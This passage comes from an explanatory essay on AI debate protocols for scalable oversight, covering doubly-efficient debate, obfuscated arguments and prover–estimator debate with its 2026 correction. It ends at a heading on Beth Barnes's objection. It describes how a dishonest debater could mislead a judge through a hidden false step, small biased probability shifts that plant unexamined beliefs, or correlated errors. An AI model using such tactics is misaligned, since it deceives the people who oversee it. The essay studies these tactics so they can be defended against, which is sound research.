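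Rumours also spread in late November that an AI company had found a polynomial-time way to factor. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. Anthropic did publish an attack on lattice problems, which many people had adopted to replace factoring in encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, points out that this attack needs a quantum computer and would be impractical even with one, because its constants are so large.

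In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work, do not affect the American government's new encryption standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are nevertheless moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans. As of early December 2026, nobody has published a feasible way to factor RSA-2048, but the companies are withholding their methods, so the public cannot tell whether factoring is among the problems they have weakened.

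If factoring turned out to be easy, the honest debater could name the false claim about RSA-2048 and win. The recipe for obfuscated arguments would still work, because it doesn't use number theory. Defeating it would take something like a practical method for solving every problem in NP, and even that would work only where a computer can check each small step, since a false step is then a witness that the method would find.

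When people have to judge the small steps, the theory needs no unproved assumption. Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 questions to the human-judgement oracle, exactly one answer goes against it, and the oracle is otherwise a black box. A debater then has to ask about 512 questions on average to find the bad answer. Every extra round of splitting doubles that number, and a faster computer doesn't help, because the debater can learn the answers only by asking. Real people are more predictable than a black box, so a debater who has learned how they judge might go straight to the step they would reject.

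## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest side that runs in polynomial time

An honest debater without enough computing power to find the flaw in a false argument may lose to it. One way to prevent this is to allow only debates in which the honest side has enough computing power to do its part. Cryptographers had already set a similar requirement for a problem that involves no human judgement, in which a customer pays a remote computer to run a calculation and wants to check the result without rerunning it.

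### Paying strangers to compute

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; full version of a paper first presented in 2008) gives the example of SETI@home, whose volunteers let their home computers search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A malicious volunteer could report that a recording contains no signal without searching it. The project could not check every report by redoing the search, because it had recruited volunteers to avoid doing the search itself.

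Earlier work on interactive proofs did not offer a suitable honest prover. Complexity theorists often let him do infeasible computations. Cryptographers held him to polynomial time but let him use a secret, such as the factors of the number in question. That is reasonable if he made the number himself by multiplying two primes, but a SETI@home volunteer gets his recording from the project and has no secret about it. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted proofs that an ordinary machine could produce from the question alone. They called them proofs for "muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Oded Goldreich notes in his survey, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, that older proof systems can still be useful when the prover knows something the verifier doesn't, such as a witness. A prover who already has the factors resembles the economists' informed sender,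 unlike a muggle, who has to compute the answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted the verifier to do little more work than reading the question, the honest prover to run in polynomial time, and a cheating prover to fail however much computing power he has. A polynomial-time verifier could find the answer herself, but checking the prover's answer can take her far fewer steps. If a job takes n³ steps and checking it takes 100n, then for n = 10,000 the verifier does a million steps instead of a trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved savings of this kind for jobs that many processors working in parallel can finish quickly.

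In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) had the customer hire several servers and get the right answer as long as at least one is honest, even though she doesn't know which. If two servers give different results, they can narrow the disagreement to a single step by repeated halving, as in the debate about primes, and she carries out that step herself. The servers summarise their memory in short fingerprints, so she never has to read it in full. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a prototype called Quin that handles ordinary Windows programs and reports tests on live cloud servers. According to Canetti in *Refereed Learning*, a protocol from this work is now in commercial use, in an application where the servers compete and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful.

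The honest server only has to run the customer's program, keep a record, and find the first place where the other server's record differs from its own. The other server cannot prepare an argument with a flaw that is hard to find, because the customer chose the program and anyone can run it with the same amount of computation.

### What the definition demands

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this idea to AI debate in 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. In their version, the program may also query the human-judgement oracle, and the debaters need no cryptography.

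A protocol's efficiency depends on the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions she puts to the oracle. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work. Her running time may grow at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single question, and she should ask far fewer questions than the program does, ideally a fixed number.

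The honest debater must succeed with at least the stated probability against every possible opponent. The definition first fixes the honest debater's program and then allows any opponent, including one with unlimited computing power designed specifically to beat that program. If the order were reversed, the definition would require only that each liar lose to some honest program, which would be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a liar claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some X. A short program that names the smaller factor certainly exists, because the program could simply contain that number of about 300 digits, but nobody knows how to write it. The definition rules out this trick by requiring one honest program that works for every question and every liar.

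The limits on computing power are just as important. In the 2018 theory, the honest strategy is also fixed first and beats every opponent, but it may need 2^150 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest side to polynomial time and leave the liar unlimited. They regard this as a formal version of the idea that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie". Under their definition, a liar who uses a thousand times as much computation still wins no more often than the protocol allows, though lying itself need not take more computation.

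Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to justify training AI systems by having them debate copies of themselves. The copy that argues for the correct answer has a strategy with the higher expected payoff, even if it is limited to polynomial-time strategies. But the theorem guarantees only that such a strategy exists, and training might not find it.

### One wrong step in a million

Suppose a firm wants to know whether the seller of a company hid a debt. It has written instructions for reviewing the seller's files, and carrying them out takes a million steps. In 50,000 of those steps, the instructions call for human judgement, such as whether a particular email shows that the seller knew about the debt. The other steps are routine, like opening the next document or adding one to a count. Alice claims that the answer is yes, and Bob disputes it. The protocol resembles the debate about the gates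 of a circuit, but some steps are now questions for a person:

1. Alice writes the whole transcript, with the result of every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks whether it follows from them. If the step is a question of judgement, she puts it to a person. Alice wins if the step is right and Bob wins if it is wrong.

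Suppose the correct answer is no. Alice predicts at step 402,117 that a person would say the email shows knowledge of the debt, when a person would say it doesn't. She does everything after that correctly. Many of the remaining 597,883 entries may differ from the true ones, but each follows from the entries before it. If Bob names one of those, the judge will find nothing wrong with it and Bob will lose. So Bob carries out the instructions himself and names the first step where his transcript differs from Alice's. Everything before that step is correct in both, so the judge sees correct inputs and a false result.

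If Alice's answer is false, Bob can always name a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. If every step did follow, the last step, which is the answer, would be correct. If Alice's transcript is correct, every step will pass the judge's check, whatever Bob says.

If a person needs a minute for each question, answering all 50,000 would take more than 800 hours, but the debate requires a person to answer only one. The judge also reads the 20-bit number of the disputed step and the text of the question. If the question is 2,000 bits long, or about two sentences, she looks up 2,000 entries by their 20-bit addresses, about 40,000 bits in all. Alice and Bob each do the full million steps and keep track of their place in memory, which takes roughly 20 million elementary operations. This is more work than the computation alone would take, but only by a logarithmic factor.

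The judge must be able to look up entries in the transcript without reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as part of cross-examination, along with the power to question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, making a separate copy only requires running the model again without the earlier messages.

They also prove a version in which the judge reads the whole debate. It uses the halving game again, so a million steps take 20 rounds. If the program uses 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20,000 bits, but if it uses a million bits, she reads about 20 million, which is hardly better than running the program herself. Unlike in the debate about primes, Bob never has to guess which half is false, because he can run both. The part in dispute halves each round, so he does about two million steps in total.

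### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability, such as 75 per cent if three people in four would say yes. There is no longer a single correct answer for Alice to predict, so at each step she states the probability of a yes instead.

The program needs a yes-or-no answer drawn with that probability before it can continue, and neither debater can be trusted to draw it alone. So each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Suppose Alice's probability is 0.75, she picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. If either debater picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does, so a liar cannot influence it.

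Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives the debaters a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of the question.
2. Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks and have no clear methodological flaws.
3. Combine their results with a random effects model, a standard method that allows for real differences between studies.
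4. Examine the sources of those differences.

Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. Alice works through the plan, quoting the relevant text from each study to justify her decisions, while Bob checks each decision. Suppose she leaves out a study after saying that 75 per cent of people would call it flawed, and Bob objects. The judge asks a group of raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise Bob wins. The debate ends after the raters answer this one question about one study.

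If the judge accepts probabilities that are close enough to the truth, a liar can change the program's result through many small errors. Suppose a program asks a million questions on which people are evenly split, and returns the majority answer. If Alice reports each probability as 50.1 per cent instead of 50, the chance that the program returns yes rises from 50 to almost 98 per cent. To detect an error that small, the judge would need about a million answers to the disputed question, as many as the whole program uses.

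Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every probability by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. K is about 800 for the majority program. The number of human answers the judge needs grows as K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million-step program.

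| Setting | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite judgement, memory S | T log T | S log T | fixed number |
| Definite judgement, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | fixed number |
| Uncertain judgement, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the table, T is the number of steps and l is the length of a question. The entries omit constant factors, which can be very large. Even if K is 1, the printed protocol for uncertain judgement requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That number comes from generous constants in the proof and does not grow with the length of the program. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants. Ordinary statistics gives a better idea of what a practical version might need. About 1,200 answers would be enough to estimate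 a probability near 75 per cent to within 2.5 percentage points, 19 times in 20.

The condition on K excludes some of the contracts that motivated the work. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a person would approve every one. Reducing the chance of approval from 100 to 99.9 per cent for each clause cuts the contract's chance of passing to 37 per cent. K is therefore about 1,000, and K² is a million, far more than the number of clauses. One question is enough for a contract of any length if people's judgements about clauses are definite, but if those judgements vary even slightly, the guarantee holds without reducing the number of questions people must answer.

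### What the honest side still gets for free

The theorems assume that both debaters and the judge already have the program. In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan. Someone had to know that the trials should be randomised and that six weeks was long enough, and break the question into steps that a person could judge. None of that work counts towards the honest side's running time.

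Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, and the AI system must propose the plan. Alice announces a witness, which consists of the plan and a justification of each part, and the debate is about whether the witness holds up and what result it gives. The resource requirements are about the same as before, but the theorem requires the honest Alice to run in polynomial time only when she receives the witness as input. Like the economists' informed sender, she has evidence that she did not have to find. If the question is whether RSA-2048 has a factor below some X, the theorem implies that Alice can win in polynomial time if the answer is yes and somebody has given her the factor. Goldwasser and colleagues had ruled out this kind of help because a prover who receives his question from someone else has no secret information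 about it.

Being given a witness helps only Alice. If her claim is false, no valid witness exists, and Bob only has to check the one she offers. But if her claim is true and she can't find a witness, she has nothing to announce, so the judge rules against her. The judge cannot tell this case from one in which the claim is false.

One defence of the assumption is that an AI system that proposes a plan already has the plan. The protocol then checks whether that plan is good, which is what a developer most wants to know before acting on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that questions about a system's own proposals are probably the most important ones for safety. But if the system fails to find a good plan, the protocol has nothing to check and cannot determine whether a good plan exists.

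The theorems also assume that a debater can predict any human answer in a single step, so the honest side needs only one step for each human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

In the search for a hidden debt, high but imperfect accuracy would not be enough. Suppose an honest Alice predicts human answers correctly 999 times in 1,000. Her transcript contains 50,000 predictions, so about 50 will be wrong, and a dishonest Bob who predicts better than she does only has to name one of them. An honest Bob with the same accuracy as Alice also struggles when she lies once and gets everything else right. He finds about 51 places where he disagrees with her, and he is wrong at 50 of them. To have a 99 per cent chance of writing a transcript without a mistake, a debater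 would need an error rate of at most about two in ten million. A debater who knows which of its predictions are doubtful would do better than these figures suggest, but the theorem does not cover such debaters.

After training, nobody consults a human judge. Alice answers, Bob checks, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The answer depends entirely on how well the two systems learned to predict human judgement.

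The people themselves may also be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal models of debate define what is correct by human judgements, whereas a real person may carry out a check badly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries it out wrongly. In doubly-efficient debate, if most raters miss a subtle statistical error in one of the caffeine studies, the study counts as having no clear flaw, and an honest Bob who points out the error will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

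### Reasoning that is too long to write out

The protocol's main limit is that Alice must write, and Bob must check, a complete argument in which a person could judge every step. This is practical for reviewing a set of files. It may not be practical for the physicist who rejected the inventor's wheel based on long experience.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) take up this problem in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They start from the belief, common among computer scientists, that an ordinary computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so an argument that an AI system can follow should have a version that people can follow and that is only polynomially longer.

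But a polynomial can still be too large. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps in the AI version, a million steps become a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that a model may have learned quick heuristics from its training data, so a full justification might be about as long as that data. Alice could then find the answer easily but never finish the transcript the protocol requires.

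To model this, they add a second oracle representing the debaters' heuristics. Both oracles can return yes, no or "I don't know". The heuristics can answer every question that people can, and more. For any question the heuristics can answer, there is also a longer derivation of the answer in steps that people can judge.

This suggests a debate in stages. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. She writes only the short version, and Bob names a step he thinks is wrong. She then writes out the justification for only that step, Bob names a step within it, and the judge checks that one. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

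The plan fails when the heuristics return "I don't know" for all 1,000 questions in the short version. Alice can then write down definite answers, exactly one of them false, which gives her an obfuscated argument. Bob would have to work out all 1,000 justifications to find the false answer, which takes a million steps and eliminates the saving. The original protocol avoids this problem because Bob has enough compute to recompute every step.

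Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. Suppose she claims to know, for each of many ranges, that a large number has no factor in that range. Bob can multiply two primes he chose, give the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and ask whether it has a factor in a range that contains one of those primes. If she says no, he has caught her bluffing. This works only if Bob can make up questions to which he secretly knows the answers, and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

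This is not always possible. Cryptographic hash functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Suppose the question is whether some input gives an output of all zeros. Bob cannot make up an example with a known answer, because he would have to solve the puzzle himself. If the target could be any output, he could pick an input, compute its output and ask Alice for an input that produces it.

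A reader of the post asked why Alice couldn't just say she doesn't know. One of the two replied that this would count against her only if Bob's question were demonstrably about as hard as the real one, and that they did not know a useful way to formalise this comparison. They also promised a different protocol with better properties, and prover–estimator debate followed in 2025.

### Choosing which truths to tell

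An honest side with enough compute to win may still have some freedom in how it wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose it is, and Alice says so. She may also want the judge to believe that neglected maintenance was the cause, which is not under debate. She can choose true evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also hints at neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but comes away with a belief that nobody has examined.

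Milgrom's furnace salesman also selects among truths when he shows his best three test results out of ten. His buyer can allow for this because she knows he wants her to think well of the furnace. The judge of the bridge debate doesn't know which way to correct, because she has no reason to think Alice cares about maintenance. Bob has little reason to help the judge, since he gains only if the verdict goes his way and the hint doesn't affect the verdict.

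Holland and colleagues show that the protocol for uncertain judgement allows this. Bob's probability estimates contain some error, so he has to tolerate small differences between his figures and Alice's. She can therefore shift each figure slightly in a direction that depends on what she wants to convey. No single shift is large enough for Bob to challenge, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the shifts affect the answers the protocol draws at each step, so the record of a longer debate reveals more about the hidden matter.

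Their remedy is to let Bob also object that Alice's recent figures are consistently shifted in one direction. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady shift, so over 100 steps he can detect a shift about a tenth as large as he could at a single step. The debaters do no more work per step than before, but the judge has to check all 100 steps instead of one.

Holland and colleagues offer this as a partial remedy. It limits the strategy they studied but does not stop a debate from giving away other information. The check compares Alice's figures with what people would say, so it can detect a departure only when the instructions already determine the answer. If the instructions ask for one serious defect, and the bridge has both a corroded joint and a design fault, either answer is correct, so Alice can choose to name the joint without the check detecting anything.

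## Prover–estimator debate: an honest side that only has to state probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate does not help when Alice's argument is too long to write out. Older debate protocols let her expand only the part under attack, but they can leave an honest opponent like the physicist, who knew that the wheel could not speed itself up but could say only that each of the inventor's figures had a small chance of being false.

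Prover–estimator debate changes the rules so that this answer is good enough. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover then has to show where the estimates are wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) introduced the idea. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full theory, and its July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint.

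### The rules

Let Alice be the prover and Bob the estimator. Either of them may be the honest side. Before the first round, Alice says whether the main claim is true and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw that neither of them controls then comes out "true" with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
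2. She splits the claim into subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. He may link them, for instance by saying that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw that follows Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and these answers make the current claim true or false.
5. Alice gains or loses according to how the result compares with Bob's earlier probability.
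6. She picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim, and this judgement replaces the draw. The person looks at evidence from a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, so Alice cannot adapt the evidence to the route the debate has taken.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90 per cent, but the probabilities he then gives its subclaims make the claim true in only 60 per cent of draws. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.3 times the round's stake on average. If she said "too low", she loses the same amount, and if she said "about right", she gains nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow from round to round, so the person's judgement at the end counts most.

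Alice therefore gains in a round only by correctly saying whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in her argument, she can't do this.

### A false figure that nobody can find

Suppose the inventor is the prover, and he splits one turn of his wheel into 12 stretches and gives a figure for each. Together the figures imply that the wheel speeds up. Exactly one figure is false, and neither he nor the physicist can tell which without working through the whole turn.

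The physicist says that the wheel has no chance of speeding up by itself. She then says that exactly one of the 12 figures is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw contains a false figure, so the inventor's conclusion fails every time, which agrees with her first estimate. He gains nothing in this round, whatever he says about her.

The prover now has to pick a stretch. The estimator's probability that its figure is right is 11/12. If he says this is too low and a person then checks the figure, he gains 1/12 of the stake eleven times in twelve and loses 11/12 of it once in twelve. His gains and losses cancel out on average, as they do if he says it is too high. If he splits the chosen stretch into 12 shorter ones and hides the error again, her estimates are off by only 1/144 in most debates.

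The physicist wins with the reply that failed her before, without looking for the false figure. The same tactic would work for an estimator against someone who claims RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a long list of ranges.

But the physicist does need to know what the inventor can tell about his own figures. Suppose he has calculated four of them and knows they are right. He can then pick one of the four, say that 11/12 is too low, and gain 1/12 of the stake every time. To stop him, she has to give those four figures a probability of 1 and the other eight a probability of 7/8. Her estimates can differ from the truth as long as he cannot improve on them.

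### How easily a few errors overturn a conclusion

The physicist wins by assigning a little doubt to each of many subclaims, and a dishonest estimator can use the same strategy against a true claim. Whether he succeeds depends on the structure of the argument.

Suppose a researcher's statistical assumption counts as justified if more than half of the 12 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Eight papers meet both conditions and four do not. Alice, who is honest this time, claims that the assumption is justified and makes each paper a subclaim. Bob gives each paper a probability, and his error on a paper is the chance that the answer drawn for it is wrong. If his error is at most ε on every paper, how often can the drawn answers lead to the wrong conclusion about the assumption?

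The conclusion fails only if at least two of the eight supporting papers come out wrong, because seven would still be a majority. Errors on the other four can only help Alice. On average, at most 8ε of the eight papers come out wrong, so the probability that two or more do, and hence that the conclusion fails, is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε.

Bob can reach this limit. With probability 4ε he picks two of the eight papers at random and makes both come out wrong. Each paper has a one-in-four chance of being in the pair, so his error on each is exactly ε.

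The multiplier, written ρ, measures the argument's stability, and here it is 4. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε on each subclaim makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. A low ρ means a stable argument. If only seven of the 12 papers supported the assumption, one error would overturn the conclusion and ρ would be 7. If the conclusion needed all 12 subclaims to be true, ρ would be 12. Li and colleagues point out that theorists who count the queries an algorithm must make already call this quantity fractional block sensitivity. They get the same value of 4 for a two-thirds majority in a large body of papers.

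The July 2026 correction concerns the words "however the errors are linked". By linking his errors, Bob can make the error grow from 1 per cent on each paper to 4 per cent at the conclusion. The 2025 preprint ruled out errors that come in pairs, because it limited Bob's conditional probabilities: his error on each paper had to be at most ε whatever had happened to the earlier papers in the draw. With ε at 1 per cent, two or more of the eight papers then come out wrong in only about 0.27 per cent of draws, so the error seems to shrink. The corrected definition limits only the marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance of an error on each paper, and leaves Bob free to link the errors.

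Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now coauthors of the revised work. The old theorem required arguments in which errors at least halve at every level. No useful argument meets that requirement under the corrected definition, because Bob can always choose a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion and make them all fail together. Errors can therefore grow at every level, and the rewards have to allow for this.

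### Why the stakes grow

Suppose the argument about the statistical assumption has three levels, each with 12 subclaims and a ρ of 4. The stakes in the four rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so each is ρ times the one before, and the reward for the opening draw is 1/256. The main claim is true and Alice says so. Bob lies and gives it a probability of 0. He then hides the lie by making his errors as small as he can while staying consistent with what he has said. Alice says "too low" in every round and always continues with a true subclaim:

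| Stake | Bob's probability for the current claim | Share of draws or judgements that make it true | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 63/64 | 1 (a person judges it) | 1/64 |

Bob has diluted his lie from 1 to 1/64, but the stake has grown 64-fold, so he loses 1/64. If he had given up the lie in the first round by estimating every subclaim correctly, he would have lost the whole first stake, also 1/64. If he had told the truth from the start, Alice would have received only the opening reward of 1/256.

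The same holds for any strategy Bob uses. If his error on the current claim is e and his largest error on a subclaim is f, his new probabilities make the current claim come out wrong with probability at most ρf. Alice therefore gains at least (e − ρf) times the stake. She continues with the subclaim on which his error is f, and since the next stake is ρ times as large, the f term in her next gain cancels the ρf exactly. This leaves only the first stake times Bob's first error, plus the opening reward.

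Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly prove that an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument of d levels earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. This is small, but the full argument has 12³ = 1,728 claims at the bottom, and if only one were false, a debate that chose its path at random would reach it with probability 1/1,728. With six levels, the guarantee is 1/16,384, and the argument has about three million claims at the bottom.

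### Estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth

The theorem limits a dishonest prover's reward. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator of limited size keeps her average payoff at or below the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, a prover who answers 90% of questions correctly earns at most 0.9/256 + η on average.

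The proof must construct that estimator without solving the subclaims, which may be intractable, so it uses outcome indistinguishability, a notion that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. Alice receives answers to her subclaims that are either the true ones or drawn from Bob's probabilities. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if the results of any test she could run, averaged over all the questions she might face, differ by at most some small δ between the two cases. If a test could separate the cases by more than δ, she could use it to decide which subclaim to pick and whether to say "too high" or "too low". Without such a test, she earns almost nothing in any round.

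The construction starts with a Bob who thinks every combination of answers is equally likely. The inventor's 12 figures have 2^12, or 4,096, combinations. If some test separates Bob's draws from the truth, he shifts his probabilities to close the gap. For example, a test might show that the inventor's figures for the top of the wheel are right more often than Bob thinks. Bob then raises his probabilities for those figures, and the search for another successful test begins. This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard way to correct guesses step by step, and known results show that after a limited number of corrections no test will succeed. The finished estimator only has to repeat the corrections in order. It can run the tests because it may consult copies of Alice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the construction as repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

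Nobody could carry out this construction, because checking whether a test separates Bob's draws from the truth requires knowing the truth about the subclaims over the whole range of questions, which would take exponential computing power. For the wheel, that would mean working through every turn of every wheel an inventor might propose. The proof uses gradient descent only to count the corrections, and since there are few enough of them, a small estimator must exist.

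"Small" is relative. The bound on the number of gates in the estimator's circuit grows as

q × 2^(2q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term appears because the estimator keeps a probability for every combination of answers. In the example, q is 12 and d is 3. Let the question be 1,000 bits long and η be 1/2,560, a tenth of the honest prover's guaranteed payoff. The formula then gives about 10^19 gates, each of which may consult Alice, and it leaves out a constant factor. A thirteenth subclaim would more than quadruple the number. A review that treated 300 papers as 300 subclaims could have the same ρ of 4, but the bound would contain a factor of 2^600.

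For a fixed number of subclaims, the estimator's size grows only polynomially with the length of the question and the accuracy required. This is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean when they call the estimator's effort comparable to the prover's. It is much better than having to factor RSA-2048, but for the three-level debate about 12 papers, the theorem does not guarantee an estimator small enough to run in practice. An actual estimator might be far smaller than the bound, which allows for every possible prover.

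### What an existence proof gives to training

A developer who trains two systems by prover–estimator debate cannot use the proof's method for constructing Bob. She has to hope that ordinary training, in which Bob adjusts to his wins and losses, leads to estimates about as good. The theorem removes one reason this might fail, because it shows that a winning strategy of bounded size exists. In the older debates, an honest opponent might have had no feasible winning strategy, and then no amount of training would have helped.

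A good Bob may still be impossible to find. The theorem shows that one exists for any fixed Alice and range of questions. Unlike the definition of doubly-efficient debate, it therefore does not exclude a Bob who wins only because he has the unknown factor of RSA-2048 built in. Bob cannot simply memorise the answers when the questions are varied, and the proof builds him largely from Alice's own abilities, which copies of the same model would share. But experiments are needed to determine whether training finds him.

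The order also affects how the developer should train. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers all but a small share of the questions correctly, provided nearly all of them have stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer. To imitate this order, training has to let Bob catch up with each change in Alice. Li and colleagues consider this much less stable and tractable in practice than training for a game in which honesty is best whatever the other side does.

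According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. If the payoff reaches the guaranteed level, her answers are mostly correct, and if it stays well below, the system could not find stable arguments that it knew to be true. The developer needs no answer key to measure this payoff. However, a payoff of 1/256 is evidence of honesty only if Bob is playing close to his best response, because a dishonest Alice could earn as much against a badly trained Bob.

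Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest open experimental question is how to design a training set-up that works. They suspect that the protocol as written is too restrictive for this, and suggest keeping its main features: the prover chooses where to continue, the estimator expresses uncertainty, and the prover is rewarded for predicting the estimator's inconsistencies.

### What the honest prover has to know

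The guarantee of 1/256 requires that Alice can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim that could come up at any level of her decomposition. She needs this to see where Bob's error is largest and in which direction it lies. She also has to find a stable decomposition. One is enough, even if all the others are unstable, but the theorem does not cover the work of finding it.

The honest prover closely resembles the economists' informed sender. The honest estimator has limited work to do and need not know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the honest prover's knowledge and call this assumption provability.

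In a reply under the 2025 post, Irving explained why the provability condition cannot be dropped. Mathematicians have a standard way to rewrite a problem as one about polynomials, which spreads the answer over a great many related values. Each value is then a piece of evidence, and the argument becomes very stable. But the prover would have to compute those values, which may be far harder than solving the original problem. Without the condition, every problem would appear to have a stable argument, even though no debater could make it.

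The honest estimator needs to know what the prover knows. A reader asked Irving what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the wheel example, an inventor who knew this would pick a sound stretch every time and correctly say that the physicist's 11/12 was too low. Irving replied that the theory assumes that both debaters can draw on the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob has no defence against. In the economic models, by contrast, an opponent who had learned less could sometimes still be useful because he had evidence of his own.

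### True claims that the protocol rejects

Suppose the main claim is true, and at each of three levels a claim is true only if all 12 of its subclaims are. Alice knows every answer. Bob says that the main claim is false, then that exactly one of its 12 subclaims is false, and continues this way, so his error shrinks by a factor of 12 at each level and is 1/1,728 in the last round. The stakes grow only fourfold each round, so Alice earns 1/1,728 in total instead of 1/256. Raising the stakes twelvefold each round would not help much, because her guarantee would then be 1/12^4, or about 1/20,000.

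Bob is attacking a true claim the same way the physicist attacked the inventor's false one. Alice's argument has the same form as the inventor's, and nobody can tell them apart without knowing about the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both. An honest prover may lose with a true but unstable argument, but an honest estimator can defeat a false one without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

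They also defend the condition as reasonable. When each step depends on imprecise human judgement, people should distrust a conclusion that any single step could overturn. Scientists who combine many studies routinely drop one at a time to see whether the result changes. This defence suits the question about the 12 papers. It suits a contract less well, because one bad clause in 1,000 may make the whole contract bad, and it does not suit a mathematical proof at all, because each step of a proof can be certain.

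The 2025 post offered a way to make delicate arguments stable. If many independent pieces of evidence supported each judgement, the debaters could take a majority vote among them. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving admitted that a judge would need some way of knowing that the pieces were independent.

The corrected definition creates a harder problem. Suppose a conclusion needs 12 subclaims, and Alice backs each with five pieces of evidence and a majority vote. Bob says that one subclaim, chosen at random, is false because three of its five pieces of evidence, also chosen at random, are false. He then gives each piece an error of only 1/12 × 3/5 = 1/20 and still overturns the conclusion every time. The value of ρ has gone up from 12 to 20. Voting protects a conclusion against independent errors, but Bob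 can correlate the errors in his estimates even if the evidence is independent in the world.

An argument that consists of a majority vote is stable, as with the papers, but adding votes to an argument that needs every step does not make it stable. So for each kind of question, it matters whether a case for the right answer can rest on many considerations, only some of which have to hold.

### Beth Barnes's objection

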